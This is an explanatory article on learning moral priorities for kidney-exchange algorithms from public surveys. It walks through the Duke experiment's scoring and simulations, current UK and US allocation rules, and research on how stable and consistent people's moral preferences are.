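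They think most worries about harmful machines call for ordinary safety measures, such as the guard on a lawnmower. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where they use it. Even the designers of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, may not know its next move, but this does no harm on a Go board.

Some researchers hope that machines will reason about morality better than people do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that we would need a standard of moral truth to tell whether they did, and every account of how we could know such truths faces serious objections. Even if machines were better, people who handed over their moral decisions might lose the ability to make them well. The two philosophers therefore call for a moratorium on selling robots that can supposedly reason about ethics.

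The main argument for giving moral decisions to machines is that they make morally loaded choices anyway. Conitzer warns against ignoring the moral side of these choices or naively assuming that people can always step in to make them.

This reply works well for kidney exchange. If two plans give the same number of transplants, a program without moral priorities still has to choose one, and some detail of the software determines which patient misses out. Nobody can act as Corti's operator, because nobody can look through all the plans. Surgeons can still refuse a transplant, as Schaich Borg points out. But donors give only if their own patients receive a kidney, so one refusal in a three-way swap would stop all three transplants.

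However, the reply doesn't show that the program should consider age or drinking. An exchange could break ties by lottery, which would also be a moral decision, but one people could make without surveys or machine learning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are right that a machine can make morally important choices without being a moral reasoner, and their moratorium would hardly affect an exchange that simply published its weights. Their objections are more serious for the Duke team's original aim, a system that makes moral judgments across many realistic situations.

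The loss of moral skill is also less of a worry for a kidney exchange than for a hospital committee, because nobody could do the search for matches by hand. People can still decide which patients should have priority, but an exchange's committee would no longer make that decision if the exchange took its weights straight from a survey.

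## How did the kidney exchange experiment work, and what did it find?

Freedman and colleagues carried out the machine-learning half of the Duke plan, from a public survey to a working program. They asked members of the public which patients should come first, turned the answers into weights, and simulated an exchange that used the weights to choose between equally large sets of transplants. They ran the experiment in 2016 and 2017 and presented it at the AAAI conference in February 2018, where it received an honourable mention for outstanding student paper. They published a longer version in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2020.

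### The exchange as a graph

Computer scientists usually describe a kidney exchange as a *compatibility graph*, in which each point is a patient-donor pair. An arrow runs from one pair to another if the first pair's donor could give a kidney to the second pair's patient. In a closed loop of arrows, called a cycle, every donor can give a kidney and every patient can receive one.

Blood types rule out many of the arrows. A type O donor can give to any patient, a type A donor to patients with A or AB, a type B donor to patients with B or AB, and a type AB donor only to patients with AB. The simplest example Freedman and colleagues give has three pairs:

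| Pair | Patient's blood type | Donor's blood type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A |
| 2 | A | B |
| 3 | B | A |

Pair 2 can swap with pair 1 or pair 3, but not both, because its donor can give only one kidney. Either swap produces two transplants and leaves one of the type B patients without a kidney.

Exchanges usually limit cycles to two, three or four pairs, because surgeons have to perform all the operations at the same time. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Incorporate Human Values*, an undergraduate thesis on the same experiment, Freedman (2017) notes that three-way swaps make many more transplants possible, but longer cycles add little. Exchanges also use chains, which start with a donor who has no patient of her own. She gives to a stranger, whose donor gives to another patient, and so on. The graph pairs the first donor with an imaginary patient who can accept any kidney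 but doesn't need one, so the program can treat chains like cycles.

A *matching* is a set of cycles and chains in which no pair appears twice. Finding the best matching is an integer program, a problem of choosing whole numbers that make some total as large as possible:

maximise Σ w(c) × x(c)

where, for each pair, the x(c) of all the cycles and chains that contain it add up to at most 1

Here x(c) is 1 if the program chooses the cycle or chain *c* and 0 if it doesn't, and w(c) is the total weight of the transplants in *c*. If every transplant has a weight of 1, the program maximizes the number of transplants. In the example, each swap then has a total weight of 2. Both swaps include pair 2, so the program can choose only one, and they tie.

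Matching three pairs is easy, but 1,000 pairs could form as many as 332 million three-way cycles. The problem is NP-hard once an exchange allows three-way cycles, so the known exact methods can take impractically long in the worst case. The Duke team built on a method for large exchanges that Abraham, Blum and Sandholm published in 2007. The method starts with a small set of cycles, lets each x(c) be a fraction, and adds cycles until none of the remaining ones could improve the answer. It then searches for the best whole-number solution.

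### Which features should count?

The team first surveyed 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about the waiting list for kidneys and imagined that a country was writing a new policy for it. Each listed four features that the policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to.

Two researchers sorted the answers into categories. They dropped features that they assumed the existing algorithm already covered, such as medical compatibility, and categories that more people wanted to exclude than include. Eight categories remained:

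| Category | Ought to count | Ought not to count |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 80 | 10 |
| Health behaviour, such as diet and drug use | 53 | 5 |
| General health, apart from kidney disease | 44 | 9 |
| Dependents, such as children | 18 | 5 |
| Criminal record | 9 | 4 |
| Expected future life | 8 | 1 |
| Contribution to society | 7 | 3 |
| Attitude and mental preparation | 6 | 0 |

The team kept the first three, because the number of mentions fell sharply after that.

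The result for age is less clear than it looks, because the survey gave age as its example of a feature. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably led more people to mention it. They had chosen age because it often came up in informal trials and US policy already considered it to some extent. The questionnaire in Freedman's thesis used the same example for both questions, but the question about what ought to count came first. Anyone prompted to write "age" there was unlikely to write it again on the next page, so the example may also have made the split of 80 to 10 more lopsided.

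The other numbers measure what came to people's minds. Only 13 people mentioned criminal records, and the researchers point out that perhaps 30 would have wanted them to count if asked directly. Of the nine who mentioned a patient's expected future, eight wanted it to count, the same proportion as for age. A feature could therefore miss the final list because few people thought of it, even if most would have approved.

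### 8,092 choices between two patients

For the second survey, the team gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problems. The team set the younger age at 30 so that all the heavy drinkers would be old enough to drink legally. They specified drinking before the diagnosis because patients who drink afterwards can't stay on the waiting list.

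The team recruited 289 new participants, again through Mechanical Turk. Each judged all 28 pairs of the eight resulting patient profiles in random order, for a total of 8,092 choices. For each pair, they imagined that a single kidney was available and chose who should get it. Half the participants saw the two patients in the opposite order on the screen, which made almost no difference.

| Patient | How often participants chose this patient | Fitted score |
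|---|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 63.2% | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 36.3% | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 23.7% | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 6.4% | 0.003 |

"Healthy" here means having no other major health problems, and "cancer" means skin cancer in remission. The percentages are calculated from the raw counts in Freedman's thesis.

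Participants held heavy drinking against a patient more than they did cancer. When they had to choose between a 30-year-old with cancer who rarely drank and a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily, 201 chose the patient with cancer and 88 chose the heavy drinker. Freedman and colleagues warn that the result might differ for other habits and illnesses, such as drinking soda or a cancer that isn't in remission.

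Both surveys described a waiting list, although the team wanted weights for an exchange. On the list, a patient waits for a stranger's kidney. In an exchange, she brings a donor whose kidney will help somebody else, and people might think she deserves some priority for that. The difference probably matters little when the program chooses between two patients who have both brought donors, but it would matter more if an exchange compared a patient who has a donor with one who doesn't.

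### From choices to scores

The fitted scores in the table come from the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each choice as a contest between two profiles. Each profile *i* has a score p(i), and the probability that a participant chooses *i* over *j* is:

P(i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

Only the ratios between scores matter, so the team set the top score to 1. They then used software to find the scores that made the participants' answers most probable. Suppose one participant chooses the first of two patients and the next chooses the second. The probability of these two answers is p(1) × p(2) / (p(1) + p(2))², which is highest when the two patients' scores are equal.

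The top profile has a score of 1.000, and the same patient with cancer has a score of 0.236. The model therefore predicts that a participant will choose the top profile over the other with a probability of 1.000/1.236, or 81%. Of the 289 participants, 258 (89%) chose it. The model can't match every result, because it has only seven adjustable scores for 28 pairs.

The model's largest error is on a pair of patients that the team used as the example on its conference poster. One is 70, rarely drank and is otherwise healthy. The other is 30, drank heavily and has had skin cancer. Participants chose the younger patient by 151 to 138. But the model's scores, 0.070 for the older patient and 0.036 for the younger, imply that 66% of people would choose the older one, and a program using these scores to break ties would always choose him.

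This is because a profile's position depends on how it does against all the others. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, the model predicts each profile's actual total number of wins. A profile with a higher score also has a better chance against every opponent, so if everyone judges every pair, ranking the profiles by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. The Borda count also gives this order, since it awards a profile one point each time a participant prefers it to another.

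The older patient won more contests in total partly because the survey's choice of profiles gave him easier opponents. Three of the other profiles are like his but with cancer, heavy drinking or both, and he was chosen at least 89% of the time against each of them. The younger patient has only one such opponent, a 70-year-old who is otherwise the same.

In the other 27 pairs, the order of the scores agrees with the majority. A voting rule that followed the majority in each pair would give a consistent ranking that differs from the scores only in swapping these two profiles. The margin of 13 votes is small enough to be due to chance, so neither ranking clearly describes public opinion better. But an exchange has to use one of them, and its choice decides which of these two patients gets the kidney.

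### An apparent error in a table

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model, in which age, drinking and cancer each have a separate effect on a patient's score, and these effects add up on a logarithmic scale. If heavy drinking multiplies the score by one number and cancer by another, having both should multiply it by both numbers.

The published scores don't follow this rule. A healthy young patient who drinks heavily scores 0.291, and a young patient with cancer who rarely drinks scores 0.132. Under the rule, a young patient who drinks heavily and has cancer should score 0.291 × 0.132, or 0.038, but the table gives 0.089.

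The likely explanation is that somebody pasted the column in the wrong order. The team had numbered the profiles from 1 to 8, but the rows of the table are in order of popularity, which is 1, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7, 6, 8. If we read the column in numerical order instead, all eight scores fit:

| Profile number | Patient | Score as printed | Score if the column is in numerical order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 | 1.000 |
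| 3 | 30, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.132 | 0.291 |
| 2 | 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.291 | 0.132 |
| 5 | 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.038 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 30, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.089 | 0.038 |
| 7 | 70, rarely drinks, cancer | 0.012 | 0.026 |
| 6 | 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.026 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 70, drinks heavily, cancer | 0.003 | 0.003 |

For example, being 70 multiplies the score by 0.089 and heavy drinking multiplies it by 0.132. The corrected score for profile 6 is the product, 0.012.

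This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the conference paper, the journal article and the preprint all print the same numbers. But the corrected scores also make more sense. The printed scores imply that people count cancer against a patient more than heavy drinking, which contradicts the survey answers. After the correction, age matters most, then drinking, then cancer, and the eight profiles come in the same order as in the main model. The error doesn't affect the simulations, which used the main model's scores.

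### Using the scores only to break ties

Putting the scores into the integer program as weights would be simple, but the program might then save fewer people. Freedman and colleagues give another example, in which a pair can join either a two-way swap with one other pair or a three-way swap with two others. The program has to choose between giving kidneys to one more patient or to two.

Suppose the program must choose between one patient with the top profile, who scores 1.000, and two patients who are the same except that they have had skin cancer. Those two score 0.236 each, or 0.472 together, so the program would save the one patient instead of the two. The survey doesn't support this choice, because participants compared one patient with another and were never asked how many patients of one kind should outweigh one of another kind. A score of 0.236 means that people rarely prefer the patient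 with cancer, but it doesn't follow that saving her is only about a quarter as important.

The team therefore solves the problem in two stages:

1. Give every transplant a weight of 1, find the largest possible number of transplants, and call it Q.
2. Replace the weights with the patients' scores and solve the problem again, with the added condition that the matching must include at least Q transplants.

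The scores then affect only the choice among matchings of the maximum size. In the three-pair example, both swaps give two transplants, and the patient in pair 2 gets a kidney either way. Her score adds the same amount to both totals, so the program chooses whichever of the other two patients has the higher score.

The first stage is also a moral decision, and the researchers made it themselves. Freedman writes in the thesis that many people would rather save 99 otherwise healthy children than 100 elderly and sick adults. She suggests that later surveys could ask about such choices, and an exchange could then use the answers to decide when to give up a transplant. The two-stage method is more cautious than this, and it suits the data the team had.

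### Five simulated years

To see what difference the scores would make, the team simulated a kidney exchange in which pairs arrived and left every day. Each day, the program matched as many of the waiting pairs as it could, and the rest stayed in the pool. Each planned match had a 50% chance of going ahead, because real transplants often fall through when doctors discover an incompatibility late or a surgeon rejects the organ. The team modelled the simulated population on the US exchange where data were available, and otherwise on the general US population.

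Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each with the ordinary program and with the one that used the scores. Both matched about 61.7% of all pairs. Similar totals were likely, though not guaranteed, because both programs find the maximum number of transplants each day. Matching different patients today changes who is still waiting tomorrow, which could have made later matches easier or harder to find.

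The distribution of kidneys changed much more. The ordinary program ignores the profiles, so it matched about 62% of patients in each profile group. The program with the scores matched patients in the top group nearly twice as often as those in the bottom one. The scores only broke ties, but ties were common enough to change many patients' chances of getting a kidney.

Nearly all of this effect was on *underdemanded* pairs, in which the patient has type O blood, the donor has type AB blood, or both. A type O patient needs a type O donor, but such donors can usually give directly to their own patients, so relatively few enter an exchange. A type AB donor can give only to a type AB patient. These pairs therefore compete for few possible matches, and some must go unmatched. The program matched the other pairs at about the same high rates with or without the scores, because an exchange has less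 need to choose between them.

A patient's blood type thus determined how much the public's view of her mattered. An older, heavy-drinking patient with many compatible donors would probably get a kidney under either program. If she had type O blood, the public's judgment could keep her from getting one. Freedman and colleagues take no position on whether this counts for or against using such scores.

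The last simulation tested whether the size of the scores mattered. The team kept the profiles in the same order but replaced their scores with numbers that fell in steps of 0.001, from 1.000 for the top profile to 0.993 for the last. The results hardly changed. In a simple tie, the program chooses one patient over another, and that choice depends only on whose score is higher.

The sizes of the scores can matter when a tie involves more patients. Suppose the program can save either the patients ranked first and last or those ranked second and third. With the original scores, the first and last patients have the higher total, 1.003 against 0.339, but with the evenly spaced scores, the second and third do, 1.997 against 1.993. Such conflicts must have been too rare in the simulations to change the overall results.

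The team didn't need the statistical model to rank the profiles, because counting how often participants chose each one gives the same order. A real exchange would need a survey with too many profiles for everyone to judge every pair. The model would be more useful there, because it could estimate scores for patients whom few or no participants had compared.

### Sampling from people's disagreements

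A single set of scores always gives the same answer, even when people are closely divided. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), a follow-up paper written at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a version of the program that instead uses the whole range of views in the same survey.

The method uses a model that the economists Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes developed to study demand for products such as cars. It describes the value of giving a kidney to a patient as:

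value = β₁ × young + β₂ × rarely drinks + β₃ × healthy + error

Each feature is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if she doesn't. The three weights vary from person to person, and the model estimates their averages, how much they vary and how they vary together. Someone with weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 would value the older patient on the poster at 2.5 and the younger one at 2, and so would give the kidney to the older patient. Someone with weights of 3, 1 and 0.5 would value them at 1.5 and 3 and would choose the younger one.

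Whenever a new pair joins the exchange, the program draws a random set of weights from this distribution and uses them to value every patient who could receive that pair's kidney. The weights are a random sample of the public's views, not the donor's own. The program still considers only matchings with the maximum number of transplants.

Freedman also introduced a new measure of success, called *donation rank*. For each transplant, it gives the position of the recipient's profile among the eight, according to the weights drawn for the donor's pair. A rank of 1 means that the kidney went to the kind of patient those weights favour most, and a rank of 8 means that it went to the kind they favour least. Over 50 simulations of five years for each program, the median results were:

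| How the program breaks ties | Average donation rank |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.06 |
| With one set of scores | 3.66 |
| With sampled weights | 3.24 |

All three programs matched about 62% of the patients. Patients with the top profile almost always found a match when the program used one set of scores. The differences between profiles were smaller with sampled weights, though popular profiles still did better.

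The improvement in rank is weak evidence that the new method is better, because the measure uses the same weights that the program is designed to satisfy. The program should therefore score better on it than programs designed without those weights. The ranks do show how far varied preferences can be satisfied by choosing among tied options. Sampling improved on random choice by roughly twice as much as a single set of scores did.

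The method works like a lottery that gives each view influence in proportion to how common it is. This protects minority views, but it also gives some influence to mistakes. In the survey, 11 people preferred a young, healthy heavy drinker to a young, healthy patient who rarely drank. Some may have had a reason and others may have clicked on the wrong patient, but the program can't distinguish between them. The error term in the formula adds further randomness to each patient's value.

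The way the program adds up the values also causes a problem. In the three-pair example, suppose the weights drawn for pair 2 give patient 1 a value of 0.8 and patient 3 a value of 0.6, so patient 1 should get pair 2's kidney. But each swap also gives patient 2 a kidney, and the program values that transplant using the weights drawn for whichever pair supplies the kidney. If pair 1's weights give patient 2 a value of 0.3 and pair 3's give 0.7, the swap with pair 1 totals 1.1 and the swap with pair 3 totals 1.3, so patient 3 gets the kidney. Patient 1 loses because the randomly drawn weights give patient 2 different values in the two swaps, even though patient 2 would receive a kidney either way. With a single set of scores, patient 2 counts the same in both swaps and this can't happen.

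### From the experiment to real exchanges

Freedman and colleagues describe their method as a hybrid of the top-down and bottom-up approaches to machine ethics. The list of acceptable features supplies a little theory, which keeps the program from learning to use race, for example, and lets people understand its decisions. The survey choices determine how much each feature matters. This description is fair, but the theory is thin, since the list itself came from a survey. The researchers themselves added the system's strongest principle, that more transplants are always better. They admit that leaving out race doesn't exclude subtler forms of bias.

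The researchers don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. A real system would need more than two values for features such as age, and whoever sets the priorities should be able to ask experts how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects. Patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should also have a say. The participants weren't representative of the public. According to Freedman's thesis, almost half were between 26 and 35. The researchers conclude only that there are no fundamental technical obstacles to building such a system, and the experiment supports that.

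No kidney exchange is known to have adopted weights learned from a public survey. The current British rules come from an advisory group at NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs the scheme. They are set out in NHSBT's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) and took effect on 10 April 2026. Four times a year, a computer program searches for the best set of exchanges by applying a series of criteria in order. Each later criterion can only break ties left by the earlier ones.

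The British scheme first maximizes the number of two-way exchanges, including those contained within three-way exchanges, and then the total number of transplants. If one transplant in such a three-way exchange falls through, the other two pairs may still be able to swap. The scheme may therefore accept a plan with fewer transplants that is less likely to collapse, whereas the Duke program always maximizes the number of transplants first.

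The last criterion is a score for each transplant, which has a role much like that of the Duke scores. It is the sum of four parts:

| Reason | Points |
|---|---|
| Earlier matching runs the patient has taken part in | 50 for each run |
| How hard the patient's antibodies make it to find a match | 0 to 50 |
| How well the tissue types match | 0 to 15 |
| The two donors' ages are less than 20 years apart | 3 |

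Waiting can outweigh the other three parts of the score combined, since two extra runs are worth 100 points and those parts add up to at most 68. The score doesn't include the patient's age or drinking. An exchange could add survey weights at this stage without redesigning the program, but they would have less effect than in the Duke simulations if the existing points had already broken most ties.

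Committees also set the priorities in the US national programme. OPTN's kidney committee sponsored a revision of the priority points, recorded in *Revising Priority Points in Kidney Paired Donation Program* (2019). The board approved it in December 2015, before the Duke surveys began, and it took effect in October 2019. According to UNOS's *KPD system priority points updated*, the revision was meant to produce more matches, especially for hard-to-match pairs.

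The American changes also included a remedy for failed exchanges. In Britain, if a donor has given a kidney but her own patient does not receive one, NHSBT moves that patient up the list for a later kidney. Both programmes recognise the kind of debt the Duke team had hoped to represent in 2015, but through rules that committees wrote.

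## Do survey answers express settled moral views?

The scores in the kidney exchange experiment came from people who had to choose one patient from each pair and judged each pair only once. Treating such answers as moral values assumes that people have a preference in every case and would give the same answer next week. The Duke researchers and their collaborators later tested both assumptions, again with questions about kidneys.

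### Preferring to flip a coin

McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, asked two groups the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient. The 62 in the other could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney", and chose this for 275 of their 930 answers, or 30%.

When people had to choose between two patients, 83% of their votes went to the more popular patient in each pair. In the group that could also flip a coin, this patient's share was 89% when the coin flips were ignored and 77% when each was counted as half a vote for each patient. Both shares should have matched the 83% if people flipped a coin only when they saw no difference between the options, as researchers often assume. If the groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin flips would have become votes for the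 more popular patient under a forced choice. A forced answer therefore shows which way a person leans, but hides that she would rather not act on it.

McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who are identical except that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. Participants who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. Forced choices may therefore be biased against people who drink more than average. A program that always breaks ties in favour of the higher score, as the one in the kidney exchange experiment did, would turn this slight preference into a fixed rule.

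People can have other reasons for declining to choose, and McElfresh and colleagues turned five possible reasons into mathematical models. Each model uses a utility *u* for how strongly a person favours giving a patient the kidney. It computes a score for each of the three possible answers, and the probability of an answer is:

P(answer) = e^(score of that answer) / (the sum of e^(score) for all three answers)

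In the model based on closeness, the score for choosing patient A is u(A) − u(B), the score for choosing patient B is u(B) − u(A), and the score for flipping a coin is a fixed threshold, λ. Suppose λ is 1 and the utilities are 2 for A and 1.5 for B. The person then flips a coin 55% of the time, chooses A 33% of the time and chooses B 12% of the time. If A's utility rises to 4, the person chooses A 81% of the time and flips a coin 18% of the time.

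To compare the models, McElfresh and colleagues ran a larger survey with 132 people in each group. Each person judged 40 random pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The researchers fitted every model to half of a person's answers and tested it on the other half. They left out 26 people who could have flipped a coin but never did, which left 106 in that group:

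| Model | When a person flips a coin | People whose answers it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The patients seem almost equal | 29 |
| Two strong candidates | Both patients have a high utility | 22 |
| Large difference | The patients' utilities are far apart | 11 |
| Two weak candidates | Both patients have a low utility | 8 |
| Conflict | Neither patient is clearly better on every feature | 0 |
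| Neural network | No stated reason | 30 |
| Standard logit model | No stated reason | 5 |
| Random answers | No stated reason | 1 |

Closeness was slightly more successful than the other four explanations. For a typical participant, it gave the participant's actual answers a probability of about 43%, compared with 44% for the model with two strong candidates and 33% for guessing. The neural network predicted some people's answers well, but for a typical participant it did slightly worse than guessing, probably because 20 answers were too few to train it.

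These results are good evidence that people differ in why they decline to choose, but weaker evidence about any one person's reasons, because the models' predictions are so similar. The model in which people flip a coin when one patient is clearly better also did surprisingly well, although it is hard to see why anyone would do that. McElfresh and colleagues acknowledge that some of their modelling assumptions may be wrong.

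### Asking the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions about who should get a kidney, up to ten times over two weeks. They ran two studies and analysed the answers of participants who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in one study and 52 in the other. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six pairs that were repeated in every session. The researchers changed the order of the patients and their features in the repeated pairs so that people would be less likely to recognise them. They chose three pairs on which they expected nearly everyone to agree and three that they expected to be controversial.

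In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on the easy pairs and between 86% and 88% on the controversial ones. All but 5 of the 52 participants changed their answer to at least one of the six pairs.

These percentages make people look more consistent than they are. Someone who chooses patient A 17 times out of 20 gives her usual answer 85% of the time, but two of her answers picked at random will differ 27% of the time. Some participants were much more consistent than others. When we allow for this, about one in five answers to the controversial questions would change if researchers gave the same survey twice.

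Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the inconsistent answers. A window asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on one controversial pair, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers. The number of features people had to compare didn't seem to matter either. In one of the easy pairs, the patients differed on all five features, as they did in the controversial pairs.

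The best predictor of how often people changed their answers was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's answers and used them to score the two patients in each pair. On the controversial pairs, people changed their answers more often when the scores were close, with a correlation of 0.43 between the difference in scores and stability. This may be partly circular, because the repeated answers helped to determine the weights. If someone chooses each patient half the time, the fitted weights will tend to score the two patients equally.

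In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by fitting the weights only to the other questions, and found the same pattern. They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so more often when more features conflicted. People who used many features were also less consistent than people who used few.

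Boerstler and colleagues also tested whether people's overall way of deciding stayed the same between sessions. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, two models of the same person made the same prediction for 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for models of different people. The researchers found this small difference surprising, since one would expect people to agree with themselves much more than with strangers.

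But the figure of 80% is too low for a fair comparison. Each model of a single session was trained on at most 60 answers, whereas the models of different people used all their sessions, which could total 600 answers, and models trained on less data make more mistakes. The researchers measured this effect by generating answers from a fixed rule, and models of separate sessions still agreed on only 89% of pairs. This suggests that about 9 of the 20 percentage points of disagreement come from people's inconsistency and the rest from the shortage of data.

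Both studies used members of the public who had nothing at stake. Doctors or patients might give steadier answers, or change them for different reasons.

### When the next question depends on the last answer

Close decisions are a particular problem for active learning, which shortens a survey by using a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. Suppose someone thinks having a dependent child should count for as much as some number of extra years of life, between 0 and 32. The program asks her to choose between a patient with a child and a childless patient who would gain 16 more years. If she chooses the extra years, having a child counts for less than 16 years to her, so the program asks about 8 years next. Five such questions narrow the answer to a range of one year. If the questions were chosen at random, it would take about 60 on average.

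This works only if her view stays the same. Suppose she starts by valuing a child at 6 years, and the program's first two questions narrow the range to between 0 and 8. She then decides that a child is worth 20 years. The program's next questions test 4, 6 and 7 years, and she chooses the patient with the child each time. It ends with an estimate of between 7 and 8 years, because its questions stay within the earlier range. Random questions would soon include some about 10 or 15 years, which could reveal her new view.

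In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested two methods that tolerate some contradictions between answers. One fits a model to the answers so far and next presents the pair of patients for which the model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks the probability of different sets of weights and selects the question whose answer should best distinguish between them.

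The researchers tested both methods on simulated people, who answered up to 50 questions by adding up weighted features. Both methods learned faster than random questioning did as long as the weights stayed the same. When the weights changed, the Bayesian method usually recovered within 20 questions if there were five features. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods often did no better than random questioning, and sometimes did worse.

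Active learning also lost much of its advantage when the simulated people decided in ways the program couldn't represent, such as using if-then rules or features that weren't in the survey. The Bayesian method still saved questions when people had fixed weights but sometimes made random mistakes between closely matched patients, but it saved almost none when their weights varied randomly from one question to the next.

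These simulations show which kinds of instability would cause trouble, but not how common they are in real people. The studies of repeated questions suggest reason to worry, because people are least stable on close decisions, which are the kind active learning selects. Surveys can't just avoid such questions, since the answers show most precisely how a person trades one feature against another.

### How people explain their choices

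Repeated answers show that people change their choices, but they don't show what people were thinking. In 2024, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans, who imagined they were helping a hospital committee design rules for allocating kidneys. Each participant compared the patients in three pairs and explained their choices. Two pairs came from the earlier study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers.

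Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way a straight line can't describe. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children, but not whether they had one or two, because the suffering would be enormous in both cases. We could write this person's values for zero, one and two children as 0, 1 and 1. A linear model has to add the same amount for each child, and the best-fitting line adds 0.5. The model then gives the first child half the importance this person does, and favours a parent of two over a parent of one when the person sees no difference.

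Participants also let one feature affect the importance of another. Two of them counted dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. A linear model with separate weights for age and dependents can't represent this unless researchers add a term that combines the two.

The main Bradley-Terry model in the kidney exchange experiment can handle both of these cases, because it gives each complete patient profile its own score. But some participants used rules that no set of scores can reproduce. One put years of life first, and looked at the number of dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means a difference of less than six years, and there are three patients:

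| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 14 | 1 |
| C | 18 | 0 |

This person chooses A over B because the years are close and A has more dependents, and chooses B over C for the same reason. But they choose C over A because the difference of eight years is large enough to decide the matter. A model that gives each patient a single score can match at most two of these choices and will treat the third as an error, even though the person followed the same rule every time.

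It isn't obvious that a machine should copy such a rule. If all three patients needed the same kidney, the rule would rank another patient above whoever received it. A designer would have to ask the person what to do in that case, and the person might then revise the rule.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds during the interviews about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said that more information might change their decisions.

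In the interviews, people gave understandable reasons for patterns that a simple model would classify as mistakes. But people may find reasons after making a choice, so their explanations are not a perfect record of how they decided. The interviews also covered only three pairs of patients, too few to show how consistently anyone would apply a rule.

### Noise, or a view still forming?

If changes in a person's answers are noise around a settled view, a researcher can collect more answers and average them, ignoring their order and giving little weight to unusual ones. If the person is still working out what they think, later answers may deserve more weight than earlier ones, and averaging could produce a view the person never held. For example, if someone first treats dependents as very important and later decides they are irrelevant, the average would treat them as moderately important.

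The time between answers can help distinguish these explanations. If answers change only because of noise, sessions a week apart should differ no more than sessions a day apart, but if a view is developing, the difference should grow with time. In the study of 404 people, Keswani and colleagues found that models of the same person agreed less as the time between sessions increased. The correlation was only −0.12, though, and growing boredom could also have caused the decline.

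The researchers divided the participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their fitted models were above or below the median for stability:

| Answers | Fitted models | People | Pattern across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on a few features, and increasingly on the most important ones |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also came to rely on fewer features |
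| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, and their importance kept shifting |

People in the two groups with stable answers may have simplified their decisions because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they were tired. A designer should probably follow their later answers if they had learned something, and their earlier ones if they were tired. The answers alone don't show which explanation is right.

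The evidence that the last group changed its views is weaker than it looks. Keswani and colleagues report a strong correlation (0.74) between the shift in these people's weights and the number of sessions. But their measure adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can only increase as sessions are added. Weights fitted to 60 somewhat random answers would vary between sessions even if the person's view stayed the same.

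The results suggest that answers varied within two weeks more because people were undecided about close cases than because they really changed their minds. People almost never changed their answers to easy questions, and the effect of time was small. But answers can also be fairly stable because a survey that repeats similar questions gives people little reason to reconsider. In the interviews, which did ask for reasons, a fifth of the participants changed a view within a single conversation.

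A third possibility is that a person has a settled view about the policy as a whole. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) point out that some moral priorities depend on what happens in other cases. Suppose someone thinks that young patients should usually come first, but that older patients should get a quarter of the kidneys. No single choice between a young and an old patient can express this view. She might choose the young patient three times out of four, and a researcher who treated the fourth answer as noise would build a program that never chose the old one. Flanigan and Si prove that comparing two options at a time can't reveal some priorities of this kind at all, even if the researcher knows they may exist.

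Instability also makes people harder to predict. In the study of 404 people, one kind of model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable than for people whose answers and models were both stable. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no fixed rule can correctly predict two different answers to the same question. For the unstable group, errors also tended to increase as more time passed after the model's training data were collected.

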